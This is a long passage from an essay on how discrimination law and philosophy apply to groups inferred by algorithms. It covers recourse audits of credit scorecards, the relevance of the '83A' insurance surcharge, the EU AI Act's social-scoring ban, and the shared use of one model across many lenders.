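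The scorecard shows how the proof works. Let *i* be 1 if an applicant's income is high enough and 0 if it isn't, and let *p* be 1 if they have no missed payments and 0 if they do. An applicant without the browsing pattern gets 2*i* + 3*p* points and needs at least 6. But neither *i* nor *p* can exceed 1, so 2*i* + 3*p* cannot exceed 5. This contradiction proves that the region "no browsing pattern" is confined, and finding it requires no data on applicants. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a contradiction exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, and the idea has been extended to features that take only whole-number values.

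Lawless and colleagues compared this method with a check of individual records in home-equity credit data, which they divided into 155 groups by characteristics that people cannot change. In the check of individual records, everyone appeared to have recourse in 91.6 per cent of the groups. Using the new method, they found that this was true of only 54.2 per cent, so the older check had missed possible applicants with fixed predictions in more than a third of the groups. In another credit dataset, 18.3 per cent of 715 groups were entirely confined.

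The researchers also examined a risk score developed for sentencing in Pennsylvania, which uses 37 features, including age and gender, and rates people as low-risk if they have fewer than 5 points. Even if people could change their whole criminal history, two groups, one of them men aged 21 to 25, could never get a low-risk rating. The researchers needed only the published scoring rules, so an outsider could do the same analysis without access to anyone's records.

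Age and gender are protected grounds, at least in some settings, so an ordinary audit could have compared these groups. The method could be more useful for clusters that nobody would think to list. When the researchers searched two credit datasets and the Twitter data without specifying a group in advance, they found at least 100 confined regions in each dataset, although each had fewer than 50 features.

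The method works only for linear models, which add up weighted features as the scorecard does, and it describes regions only by ranges, such as an age bracket. The sampling test works with any type of model, but it still assumes that features have an ordinary meaning, as income does but the brightness of a pixel doesn't. An auditor can say that age only goes up, but not which changes a person could make to a pattern of mouse movements they are unaware of. So the tests work worst for incomprehensible clusters, which are the clearest cases of artificial immutability.

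### Explanations that don't help

US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Many lenders choose these reasons with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether such reasons would help people get credit. They trained a simple linear model on the home-equity data and used SHAP to pick four reasons for each rejected applicant. Of those applicants, 41 per cent could have got approval by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent would have had to change several at once, and 22.2 per cent could not have got approval by changing any features.

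In 77.3 per cent of cases, changing any one of the four listed features would have made no difference. Some of these applicants might have succeeded by changing several features together, but they couldn't have learned this from the list. This is good evidence for Wachter's view that information doesn't necessarily give people control, and it comes from ordinary credit data rather than eye-tracking or mouse movements.

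The same researchers found cases of vagueness in a more complex model trained on other credit data. One applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 per cent or below about 50 per cent, but not at 55 per cent. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have qualified by earning at least 581 less. A letter that listed "credit utilisation" or "monthly income" would have named a feature that mattered, but the applicants could easily have changed it by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction.

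Lenders can sometimes reduce the number of fixed predictions without losing accuracy. Kothari and colleagues trained two complex models with similar accuracy on the home-equity data. One gave fixed predictions to 31.3 per cent of the applicants it rejected, and the other to 22.3 per cent. But in 2024, Cheon and colleagues reported 53.1 per cent for the second type of model on the same data, so the figure can depend heavily on how the model was trained. An auditor would have to test the model the lender uses.

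These figures probably also understate the problem, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, such as getting younger. They counted a higher income as a possible change even for someone too ill to work. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to identify harmful models, not to certify that a model is safe. They add that a lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them, so if a model always rejects a certain kind of applicant, the lender will never collect the records that could prove the model wrong.

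## Relevance to the decision

A driver may know that a letter in their house number raises the price of their car insurance, and may be able to afford to move. That driver has both information and control, but may still object that the letter has nothing to do with driving.

This kind of objection may rest on either of two claims. The first is that protected grounds such as race and sex are generally irrelevant to merit, which would explain why legislators protect them. The second is that any criterion, protected or not, must be relevant to the particular decision. Only the second could help the driver, because house numbers are not a protected ground.

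The claim about merit has exceptions. Wachter's examples are an employer who rejects a woman because she might become pregnant and one who rejects an applicant of colour for fear of how customers will react. Both employers may be right about the effect on their profits, but both are still breaking the law. So irrelevance cannot be the whole reason the law protects sex and race.

### Where the law requires relevance

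The US Supreme Court made relevance part of discrimination law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had openly discriminated against Black workers until the Civil Rights Act took effect, and then required a high-school diploma and a minimum IQ test score for certain jobs. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that Black applicants met these requirements less often, which the Court attributed to "inferior education in segregated schools", and that the requirements did not directly relate to the work. Employees who had got such jobs earlier, without a diploma or test, were still doing them satisfactorily. The Court held that a practice which excludes Black applicants is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is related to job performance, a test the Court called business necessity.

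The EU's Court of Justice set a similar test in *Bilka* (1986). Bilka, a German department store, gave part-time workers a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least fifteen years out of twenty. Most of the part-timers were women. The store said it wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court held that such a rule must meet a real business need and be both appropriate and necessary for meeting it. This test is stricter than relevance, because even if part-timers did avoid Saturdays, Bilka could perhaps have met its need by paying everyone more to work them.

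The later EU directives also require an objective justification, which the company has to prove. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks companies will seldom struggle to show a legitimate aim. In his example, an online bookshop sets prices by location to increase its profits, and people in mostly Roma streets pay 20 per cent more. Profit is probably a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about whether the shop needed to price by location to achieve it.

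Claimants can use the tests in *Griggs* and *Bilka* only after they have shown a disadvantage to a protected group, so the driver cannot use either. Anyone can invoke rational-basis review, the lenient test that US courts apply to most laws, but only against government. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the authority refused to employ people who took methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. A lower court had found many of them fit for the work, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule because it was rational for the group as a whole.

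### A relevant criterion that the law forbids

Insurers have long used sex to predict how long customers will live and how often they will crash. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) describes the traditional defence that sex is a legitimate factor because its link with these risks is statistically significant.

An EU directive of 2004 allowed this defence in part. It barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums, but let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium did so for life insurance, and the consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that the EU had made equal premiums its goal and could not let an exception to that goal last indefinitely.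 It did not find that the statistics were wrong. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had gone further, arguing that sex often stands in for things that affect risk more directly, such as work and eating habits, and that insurers use it because it is easy to record.

Ronen Avraham, a legal scholar quoted in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023), says that an insurer's business is to tell risky customers from less risky ones, but that riskiness often correlates with the characteristics policymakers want insurers to ignore. In *Test-Achats*, equality took priority over accuracy. Relevance can excuse a neutral rule that happens to harm women, but it is much less likely to excuse charging them more because they are women.

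### Number 83A

DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015) reports a comparison of 31 insurers by the Dutch consumers' association. Seventeen took postcodes into account, seven of those looked at the letters in the postcode as well as the digits, and three also used letters after the house number. One man in The Hague, who lived at 83A, paid €105 more than his neighbour at 83 for the same car insurance. SNS Reaal, one of the three, would not explain the difference, citing competition. Another insurer, ASR, said premiums differ in a street with different sorts of housing.

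Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the insurers had found a correlation between such addresses and accidents. That is the most likely explanation, but a higher premium need not reflect a higher risk. In a study of car, home contents and liability insurance, the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, found that almost half of the insurers it examined earned higher margins on loyal customers in at least one product group. Differences in risk did not always explain why these customers paid more. Loyalty may be of little use in predicting accidents, but it is relevant to how much a customer will pay before looking elsewhere. A rule that requires criteria to be relevant therefore has to specify what they must be relevant to.

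### Whether a model can make anything relevant

Wachter argues that relevance cannot limit what models do. Her argument has four steps:

1. A criterion counts as relevant if it correlates with the outcome.
2. The purpose of machine learning is to find correlations that people would not notice.
3. With enough data, it can make almost any feature look relevant.
4. So a rule that allowed every relevant criterion would allow almost every criterion.

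Her example is a model that finds a correlation between liking the colour green and being a good borrower. She concludes that relevance should play no part in deciding what discrimination law covers, because using it would "completely disable" the law where AI is concerned.

The third step is right for two statistical reasons. The first is that some features will seem to predict repayment by chance. If a lender tests 10,000 features that have no connection to repayment, it should expect about 500 of them to look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A second test on fresh data would eliminate about 475 of those, so a careful lender can deal with most of this problem.

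The other reason is that a large dataset can make a tiny difference significant, and new data will not make such a difference go away. Suppose a lender has records of 500,000 people who like green and 500,000 who don't. In one group 5.0 per cent defaulted, and in the other 5.2 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.050 × 0.950 / 500,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 500,000) ≈ 0.00044,

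or 0.044 percentage points. The gap of 0.2 points is about 4.5 times as large. If the groups really had the same default rate, a gap this big would turn up in fewer than one comparison in 100,000. With 5,000 people in each group, the same gap would be less than half a standard error, and no statistician would take any notice of it.

The lender can be confident that the difference between the groups is real, but group membership barely helps predict whether any one applicant will default. Someone shown one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, and told only which group each belonged to, could guess that the defaulter was the one from the group with the higher default rate, and toss a coin if both came from the same group. They would be right 50.5 per cent of the time.

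Whether the lender should act on the difference between the groups depends on the action. If each default costs 1,000 euros, the average loss per borrower is 50 euros in one group and 52 in the other. The difference supports a surcharge of 2 euros for the higher-risk group, which would cover the extra risk and bring in a million euros. It falls far short of supporting a refusal to lend to anyone in that group, which would turn away 474,000 people who would have repaid.

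Wachter's argument therefore succeeds against a relevance test that correlation alone can satisfy. But a court or legislature need not accept her first step and could require more than correlation.

### Four standards of relevance

There are at least four things that people could mean when they call a criterion relevant:

- **Significance:** the difference between the groups is too large to put down to chance.
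- **Predictive gain:** the criterion makes predictions noticeably better than they would be without it.
- **Causal link:** the characteristic helps to bring about the outcome, as speeding helps to cause crashes.
- **Intelligibility:** people can understand why the criterion predicts the outcome.

The letter in an address such as 83A could easily be statistically significant, because an insurer with enough customers would detect even a very small difference between addresses with a letter and those without.

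How much the letter in a driver's address improves predictions is harder to guess, because it depends on what else the insurer knows. The letter might add nothing once the insurer accounts for age, mileage and past claims. An auditor with access to the insurer's records could test this by running the pricing model with and without the letter and comparing both versions with later claims. The size of the surcharge matters too. If the average claim costs €3,000, an extra €105 a year matches the risk only if drivers at lettered addresses make 3.5 more claims a year per 100 drivers.

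The letter itself fails the causal test, since renumbering 83A as 85 would not prevent any accidents. But a letter often means that somebody has split a house into flats, which could put more cars on the street and lead to more scrapes. If so, the insurer could ask drivers where they park, and stop charging extra to the tenant of 83A who rents a garage.

The parking story also gives a possible reason why a letter in the address would be linked to accidents, but it is only a guess. If people at lettered addresses had fewer accidents, someone could explain that just as easily, perhaps by saying that people in flats drive less. An untested explanation is therefore weak evidence of relevance. ASR's remark about different sorts of housing is weaker still, because ASR does not explain why housing should affect driving.

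Italian car insurance shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge relevance. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) found that drivers born in Naples were systematically quoted higher prices, and noted that official statistics for 2022 show more road accidents, and more deaths per inhabitant, in Milan. These statistics do not settle whether birthplace is relevant, because insurers pay for all claims, including small ones, and the official figures record where accidents happen, not where drivers were born. But a driver born in Naples may live and drive in Milan, so the insurers ought to show how much birthplace improves their predictions once they know the driver's address and record.

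Knowing why a criterion predicts an outcome can make the criterion less acceptable. Many US insurers use credit-based scores, and the state insurance regulators' association wanted to know why these scores predict insurance losses. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* identifies customers' economic status as the real cause. It cites research by Barbara Kiviat, who found that policymakers were less willing to accept that people might deserve to pay more because they earned little.

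In a simpler example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, someone in a poor neighbourhood with many burglaries pays more for house insurance. The location could pass all four tests, yet the higher price adds to existing inequality. He also warns that very fine risk classification could make insurance unaffordable for some people and undermine risk pooling.

The four standards also have different consequences for incomprehensible clusters. A pattern of mouse movements could be significant and improve predictions, but it fails the intelligibility standard by definition. A law that required intelligible criteria would therefore rule out every such cluster. It would also rule out a program that detects tumours from pixel patterns that no doctor can describe, and few patients would want to give up such a program.

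An auditor's most useful standard is probably how much a criterion improves predictions, weighed against what is at stake in the decision. This standard exposes criteria that add too little, such as the colour green, and applying it requires only records and a comparison of predictions made with and without the criterion. It would not limit models as much as Wachter wants, because some strange criteria do improve predictions.

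### Whether companies have to be rational

All four standards assume that a company owes people a relevant reason, and many legal scholars deny this. Wachter quotes John Gardner, who argued that nobody has a general duty to be rational, so "our irrationality as such wrongs nobody". Larry Alexander adds that a criterion that looks irrelevant to others may be relevant to the person who uses it. On this view, a private employer may reject people for their star sign or purple shoelaces if this violates no other right, because the employer is free to choose whom to contract with and applicants have no right to the job. Some scholars accept that there may be a moral duty to avoid arbitrary criteria, but not a legal one.

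Everyday examples support part of this. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, Reinhardt mentions a teacher who groups pupils by the first letter of their surnames. The letter is irrelevant to the task, and nobody has a complaint. Reinhardt builds on the philosopher Deborah Hellman, who thinks discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. South African prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts, while white and Asian prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were practical in that climate, but they marked grown men as boys. Hellman's theory explains well why that rule was wrong, but it gives little help to the driver at 83A, because a surcharge for a letter doesn't demean anyone.

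Gardner's reply shows that irrationality is not a wrong in itself, but it leaves open whether companies sometimes owe people a reason. Public bodies have a duty not to act arbitrarily, and some private decisions resemble theirs. Dutch law, for example, requires drivers to have liability insurance, so they cannot refuse to buy it as they could refuse a restaurant meal. Even so, a driver who can get a better price from one of the 28 insurers that ignored the letter has a fairly minor complaint, though it would be more serious if most insurers copied the rule.

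An insurer that calls its prices risk-based is making a factual claim, and customers can reasonably want evidence for it. Gardner's argument is about what people owe each other in general, so a legislature can still create a more specific duty.

### The ban on social scoring

The EU has created such a duty in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, which bans some kinds of social scoring. Unlike Articles 10 and 27, it has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that the system knows, infers or predicts. The resulting score must lead to worse treatment of at least one of these kinds:

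- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data were originally generated or collected;
- treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour or its gravity.

The article does not list any grounds. In its guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission notes that the ban could cover unfair treatment of people outside the groups that discrimination law protects. Its examples of personal characteristics include a person's address, type of car and preferences, so the ban could apply to many clusters that discrimination law does not list. The guidelines do not bind the courts, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

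Several of the Commission's examples depend on whether the data is relevant to the decision. The Commission considers the ban to cover a life insurer that obtains customers' spending data from a bank and uses AI to set premiums or refuse contracts. It also considers the ban to cover a welfare agency that predicts fraud from characteristics with "no apparent connection" to fraud, such as having an internet connection. By contrast, a car insurer may use a device that records speeding and charge the driver more, if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

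Spending data might well help predict how long people live, but the Commission still treats their use as prohibited, so it requires more than a correlation. Of the four standards, intelligibility seems closest to an "apparent" connection, but the ban also concerns where data come from, which none of the four covers. A bank that judges loans by its customers' missed payments uses information from a related context, while a life insurer that buys the same information may be using it in an unrelated one.

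The driver at 83A would probably not benefit. The surcharge may come from an ordinary price table rather than an AI system, and the Commission thinks that a one-off rating is generally not enough. The driver also gave the insurer the address to buy insurance, so it does not come from an unrelated context. The driver's best remaining argument is that the surcharge is unjustified, because living at 83A isn't bad behaviour. Job applicants who lose out because of their browser face a similar problem if the employer's own website recorded the browser when they applied. They would have a stronger case if the tool relied on years of their shopping history.

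The ban also has a large exception for scoring that has a clearly defined purpose and complies with EU and national law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this exception can cover credit scoring, insurance risk scoring and fraud detection. What counts as relevant therefore often depends on other laws. For instance, the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information and forbids them to take it from social networks. The EU has no equally specific list of permitted data for car insurance.

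If a regulator investigates, the provider and deployer must show that they used only data from related contexts and that any worse treatment is justified. No one has to prove a disadvantage to a protected group first, which removes the main obstacle that unlisted clusters face in discrimination law. But enforcement has barely begun. The Danish digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices. There appear to be no published decisions on social scoring yet, so it is unclear how courts will tell related contexts from unrelated ones.

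### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and her colleague Brent Mittelstadt proposed a broader duty in 2019. They argued that European data protection law gives people fairly good control over the data they provide but much less over what companies infer from that data. For example, people can correct a wrong address, but they may have no way to dispute a company's conclusion that people at their address are bad drivers.

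The proposed right to reasonable inferences would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify and used in important decisions. A company would have to justify in advance its data, the relevance of the inference and the reliability of its methods.

The reliability requirement would exclude many of the chance correlations that a careless search turns up, but not the colour green, because the difference between 5.0 and 5.2 per cent is reliable. The other two requirements, that a company also defend its data and its inference as normatively acceptable, would have to exclude green. Applying them takes moral judgment, so two regulators could agree on every statistic about lettered addresses and still disagree about whether an address is an acceptable basis for a premium.

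Germany has tried something similar for credit scores and other scores used in contracts. Its data protection act of 2018 allows such a score only if a recognised statistical method shows that the data are relevant to the prediction and the score does not rest on address data alone. In 2023 the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts that this provision is compatible with EU data protection law.

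If the right to reasonable inferences had been law and had covered car insurance, citing competition would not have been enough for SNS Reaal. It would have had to produce its accident figures for house numbers with a letter and explain why a driver should pay more because of them. The consumers' association asked for much the same in 2015, when it said insurers should base their prices on statistics available to everyone.

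## Historical disadvantage and social salience

Immutability and relevance concern the characteristic on which a decision rests. Two other criteria, historical disadvantage and social salience, depend on whether the people who share it have suffered as a group and whether society treats them as a group at all. Drivers at addresses like 83A have a weak claim under both. They may pay more for insurance, but nobody has kept them out of schools or jobs because of the letter in their address, and few people would treat a colleague differently after learning of it.

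### Why courts help some minorities

In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat between states. The Court would presume that ordinary economic laws were rational, but in the fourth footnote Justice Harlan Stone suggested some exceptions, including laws that reflect prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities". A milk company that loses in Congress can find allies and try again, but a minority may lose every time if prejudice stops other people from joining forces with it. Judges then have a reason to examine the law more closely.

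Lawyers usually take "discrete" to mean that members are easy to identify, and "insular" to mean that they live or socialise mostly among themselves. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman objected in 1985 that such groups are often better at politics than others, because their members can find one another and organise. He thought "anonymous and diffuse" groups needed help more.

Inferred clusters are about as anonymous and diffuse as a group can be. Applicants who lose out because of their browser can't campaign against the hiring tool if none of them knows that it took the browser into account. Stone's reasoning still fits these clusters poorly, because he was worried about prejudice, and people aren't prejudiced against users of a particular browser.

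The Court considered a diffuse group in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Texas paid for schools partly through local property taxes. Demetrio Rodriguez and other parents lived in Edgewood, a mostly Mexican American district where property was worth little. In 1967–68, Edgewood taxed property at a higher rate than nearby Alamo Heights, but it had $356 per pupil and Alamo Heights had $594.

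The Court upheld the system by five votes to four. The majority could not tell whether the disadvantaged class was people below some poverty line, people poorer than their neighbours, or everyone in a poor district whatever their income. The parents also had not shown that the poorest families lived in the poorest districts. A study of Connecticut had found many poor families living near factories and shops, which bring in property tax. The majority therefore saw the class as "large, diverse, and amorphous", united only by living where there was little property to tax. Justice Barrett used the same phrase about transgender people in *Skrmetti*.

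Edgewood's residents resemble an unlisted cluster in that they had one thing in common and otherwise differed. But the parents could measure the funding gap, 238 dollars per pupil, because public records showed what each district had. Such figures did not win this case, but Edgewood later brought another with similar evidence, and in 1989 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the state's funding system under the Texas constitution. The later case did not depend on the poor being a suspect class.

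### Abiding and substantial disadvantage

If discrimination law protected only groups that had been oppressed in the past, it would exclude any group that software had recently created. Some scholars accept something close to this requirement. Wachter cites Patrick Shin's view that legally protected groups share only a history of serious injustice and a tendency for others to hold bigoted beliefs about them.

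The legal theorist Tarunabh Khaitan focuses on future disadvantage instead. He thinks discrimination law exists to reduce "abiding and substantial" disadvantage between groups. Abiding disadvantage is likely to last for some time, and substantial disadvantage is more than a minor inconvenience. Substantial disadvantage usually affects more than one area of life, such as work, housing and health, though he does not require this. Past disadvantage matters mainly because it makes future disadvantage more likely. The cause doesn't matter, so even a natural disaster could produce disadvantage that the law should correct. On this view, blue-eyed people do not deserve protection, but unattractive people might, because they do worse in many settings.

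Khaitan's test is more open to new groups than Shin's, but it requires evidence that a single audit can't provide. In the hiring example, the tool selected 8 per cent of the browser's users and 22.1 per cent of everyone else. Missing out on a job is more than an inconvenience, so the disadvantage is substantial. Whether it is abiding depends on what happens to the same people at other employers and in later years.

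### Solanke's ten questions

Iyiola Solanke, another legal scholar, bases protection on stigma. Wachter reproduces her ten questions for deciding whether a group is stigmatized. The table applies them to people on low incomes and to a hypothetical advertising segment. An advertising system would put everyone who scrolls slowly through certain websites into this segment for two weeks and show them fewer job ads.

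| Question | People on low incomes | Slow scrollers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mark arbitrary, or does it have a meaning of its own? | It has a meaning, since income affects what people can pay | Arbitrary, as far as anyone knows |
| Do people use it as a social label? | Yes | No |
| Does the label have a long history? | Yes | No |
| Can a person wish it away? | No | No, but it expires |
| Do people use it to stereotype? | Yes, for example as lazy | No, though the software generalises about them |
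| Does the stereotype dehumanise people or provoke punishment? | Often | No |
| Do the targets have little power and low status? | Yes | No more than anyone else |
| Do they suffer discrimination as a result? | Yes, for example from landlords | They see fewer job ads |
| Do they suffer exclusion? | Often | From some vacancies |
| Is something blocking their access to key resources? | Often | Only if they miss jobs they would have got |

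The case for protecting people on low incomes is strong on every question except the first. Income clearly affects whether someone can repay a loan, so a lender may have a good reason to consider it. But that reason applies to particular decisions and does not show that poor people escape stigma. Quebec already treats "social condition", including poverty, as a protected ground.

Solanke designed her questions to detect stigma, and the slow scrollers, who face none, fail all the questions about what other people think of them. Wachter doubts that stigma in the usual sense can arise when neither the members of a group nor anyone else knows who belongs to it, and she seems right.

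The last three questions concern what happens to people, and they are harder to dismiss. An auditor could largely answer them from the advertising system's records, without knowing what anyone thinks of slow scrollers. A group that people recognise usually faces both contempt and exclusion, so it hardly matters which one a test measures. The choice matters more for an inferred cluster, because its members can be excluded without being held in contempt.

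Solanke's approach also involves more judgment than a checklist suggests. She thinks it could cover overweight people and people with tattoos. But she excludes smokers, because society does not stigmatise them severely enough, and war criminals, because they deserve their stigma. Anyone applying her approach has to decide who deserves stigma, just as anyone applying the immutability test has to decide which choices are blameworthy.

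### Clusters that do not last

Wachter adds that many algorithmic groups exist only briefly. A person may belong to one for a short time, move to another, or belong to several at once, and membership does not carry over from job applications to housing the way sex or disability does. Because membership changes and the harm may be small, such as a slightly higher price, members cannot show a lasting pattern of disadvantage.

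This is a good argument against protecting slow scrollers as a group, but people can keep losing out after a cluster they belonged to has disappeared. Suppose one person loses out for scrolling slowly in March, using a certain browser in April and shopping at night in May. Someone who tracked only groups would record three small, unrelated problems and miss that the same person was disadvantaged for three months.

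### What makes a group salient

Social salience is a separate requirement. Wachter uses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, under which a group is socially salient if seeing someone as a member affects how people treat one another in many kinds of setting. Sex easily meets this definition, because people notice it at work, in shops and at the doctor's, and often behave differently as a result. People notice eye colour too, but it rarely changes how they treat one another, so it is not socially salient.

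Scholars disagree about how much more to require. Wachter reads Lippert-Rasmussen strictly, as requiring that both members and outsiders know who belongs to the group. Sophia Moreau, who also writes on the philosophy of discrimination, requires the group to be salient, to have less power than others, and to face subordination that persists in several settings, which excludes people with bushy eyebrows. She would say that a government that treated a random collection of people as inferior was acting wrongly, but not discriminating in the legal sense.

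Khaitan sets a less demanding test for what counts as a group. He points out that the law protects people from discrimination based on age and disability, although they may have no shared culture, history or sense of solidarity. Members need not even know that they belong to the group. This would remove one obstacle to protecting browser users, who don't think of themselves as a group, but society doesn't see them as one either. The case for protecting incomprehensible clusters is weaker still, because people can't perceive who belongs to a group that nobody can describe.

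However, a group's salience can change, and a formula can help create it. In the United States, lenders, landlords, insurers and some employers check people's credit records, and "bad credit" has become an ordinary way to describe someone. Credit scores acquired this meaning because they had a name and many companies used them. A cluster inside one company's model usually has no name and no use outside the company.

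### Eidelson's objection

Benjamin Eidelson, a philosopher and law professor, denies that discrimination requires a salient group. In his account, as Wachter reports it, when discrimination is wrong, it is wrong because it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to give a person's moral standing the weight it deserves. An employer can disrespect someone in this way because of their race, weight or favourite colour. Whether the employer has done so does not depend on how a society groups its members, because "it is just not up to a culture to decide". An employer who rejects people for their eye colour therefore discriminates, although Eidelson leaves open whether this is always wrong.

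The argument works well for an employer who despises people with green eyes, but less well for a model. A hiring tool that gives low scores to users of a particular browser has no attitude towards them, and the employer may not know about the pattern. Eidelson could reply that the employer showed disrespect by not bothering to find out. But that complaint is about carelessness towards applicants in general, not about the treatment of one group.

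Eidelson has also given a strong reason to care about salience. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, argues that inequality does extra harm when it follows lines such as race and sex, even if every decision is accurate. He describes several ways in which this happens:

- Employers who expect less of a visible group hire fewer of its members, who then have less reason to train, which makes the expectation come true.
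- If members of the group live and socialise together, one person's loss also deprives friends and relatives of contacts and help.
- Stigma makes other people less sympathetic to the group's troubles, so they feel less need to do anything about them.

None of this applies to the slow scrollers, because they can't adapt to an expectation they have never heard of, they don't live together, and nobody looks down on them. The same number of lost jobs therefore probably does less damage among slow scrollers than among a racial minority. This is a good reason for auditors to check race first.

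The slow scrollers have still lost the jobs, though. A version of Eidelson's first cycle can also occur without social salience. If a lender's model rejects certain people, they get fewer chances to build a credit history, and the next model may reject them because their history is short. This can happen even if neither the applicants nor the lenders have ever thought of them as a group.

Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that indirect discrimination by an algorithm is bad because it causes harm, and doubts that discrimination is best understood as limited to certain groups. The harm depends partly on how vulnerable people are. The same refusal might take a well-paid applicant an afternoon to deal with but force someone with no savings out of their home. On this view, social salience matters because it often makes people more vulnerable, though other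 things can do so too.

### Genetic information

Eidelson gives the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 as an example of a law that protects people who do not form a socially salient group. Someone with an inherited risk of cancer looks like anyone else, and strangers do not treat them differently. According to Wachter, Lippert-Rasmussen holds to his criterion of social salience and thinks the law should not protect this group.

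The example is not perfect, because there was some history of disadvantage, part of it racial. In the Act's opening findings, Congress mentioned the forced sterilisation of people with supposed genetic defects, and compulsory screening for sickle-cell anaemia, which in the United States mainly affects Black people. Congress also had a practical motive, since people might avoid useful genetic tests for fear of losing a job or health insurance.

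The Act's method is more relevant to inferred clusters than its motives. It restricts how employers and health insurers may use genetic information and when they may ask for it. Since everybody has genes, it does not single out a disadvantaged group. A legislature could restrict the use of browser data or mouse movements in the same way, without having to say who was in a cluster or where its boundaries lay. This method could therefore cover even incomprehensible clusters, provided that people can name the data that define them.

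The method also does not cover indirect disadvantage. The Act expressly excludes disparate impact claims, so an employee cannot use it to challenge a neutral rule that happens to disadvantage people with a certain gene. Similarly, a ban on browser data would not help if a model could identify much the same people by the make of their phone.

### Being born on a Tuesday

The philosopher Jannik Zeiser takes a position between Eidelson and the defenders of salience. His example of a meaningless category is being born on a Tuesday. The argument runs roughly as follows:

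1. A group suffers discrimination if it suffers systematic disadvantage, whether or not the group means anything to people.
2. So people born on a Tuesday could suffer discrimination.
3. At present, there is no information about whether any algorithmic group suffers systematic disadvantage.
4. So it is difficult to protect such groups.
5. The better course is to prevent algorithms from disadvantaging certain individuals disproportionately.

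The first step drops salience but keeps something like Khaitan's requirement of group disadvantage. If one lender charged more to people born on a Tuesday, they would have an unusual grievance but would not yet be a disadvantaged group. They would become one if most lenders, landlords and employers treated them worse, and it would then be strange to dismiss their complaint because they had never been despised as a group.

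The third step is weaker than it seems because it relies on a lack of evidence, and hardly anyone has looked for any. Most lenders have their customers' dates of birth and could easily compare approval rates by the day of the week customers were born, but they have no legal reason to. If the law protects only groups with a record of disadvantage, and auditors compare only protected groups, any disadvantage to other groups will never be recorded. Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, expect biases to become harder to identify and contest as algorithms become more complex.

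Zeiser's focus on individuals avoids part of this circularity, because an investigator can check whether the same person repeatedly loses out without knowing what that person has in common with anyone else. But the investigator needs to see decisions by many different companies.

### One model, many deployers

The groups that discrimination law protects mostly became disadvantaged over generations, but software might create such disadvantages faster. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a moral problem in itself. If one employer rejects people for an arbitrary reason, they can apply to another. It becomes a moral problem when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same arbitrary reason can then shut a person out of a large part of the job market. Creel and Hellman call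 such systems "algorithmic leviathans". Their objection applies even if the people who lose out do not form a socially salient group.

An arbitrary rule can do much more harm when many lenders share it. Suppose ten lenders each pick a day of the week at random and reject everyone born on it. Each lender rejects about one applicant in seven, but the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is only about one in 282 million. If all ten instead buy the same model, and it rejects people born on a Tuesday, about one applicant in seven cannot borrow from any of them. An audit of any single lender would find the same rejection rate in both cases.

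Something like this may have happened to Kyle Behm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts his story from a book by Cathy O'Neil. One firm after another rejected Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently picked up signs of a mental health condition. Disability law might cover that condition, but an algorithm could screen people out just as effectively for a trait that no law mentions.

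### Measuring rejection by every system

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the idea into a number. They divide the share of people who fail with every system by the share that would do so if the systems failed independently:

H = observed share failing everywhere / (failure rate 1 × failure rate 2 × … × failure rate k)

If three employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants and decide independently, we would expect 0.8 per cent of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) to be rejected by all three. If the real figure is 4 per cent, then H, the ratio of the real figure to the expected one, is 5. In experiments on three datasets, sharing training data reliably made the models' failures overlap more. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a comparison by race would have missed some of it. Results were mixed for models adapted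 from the same large base model.

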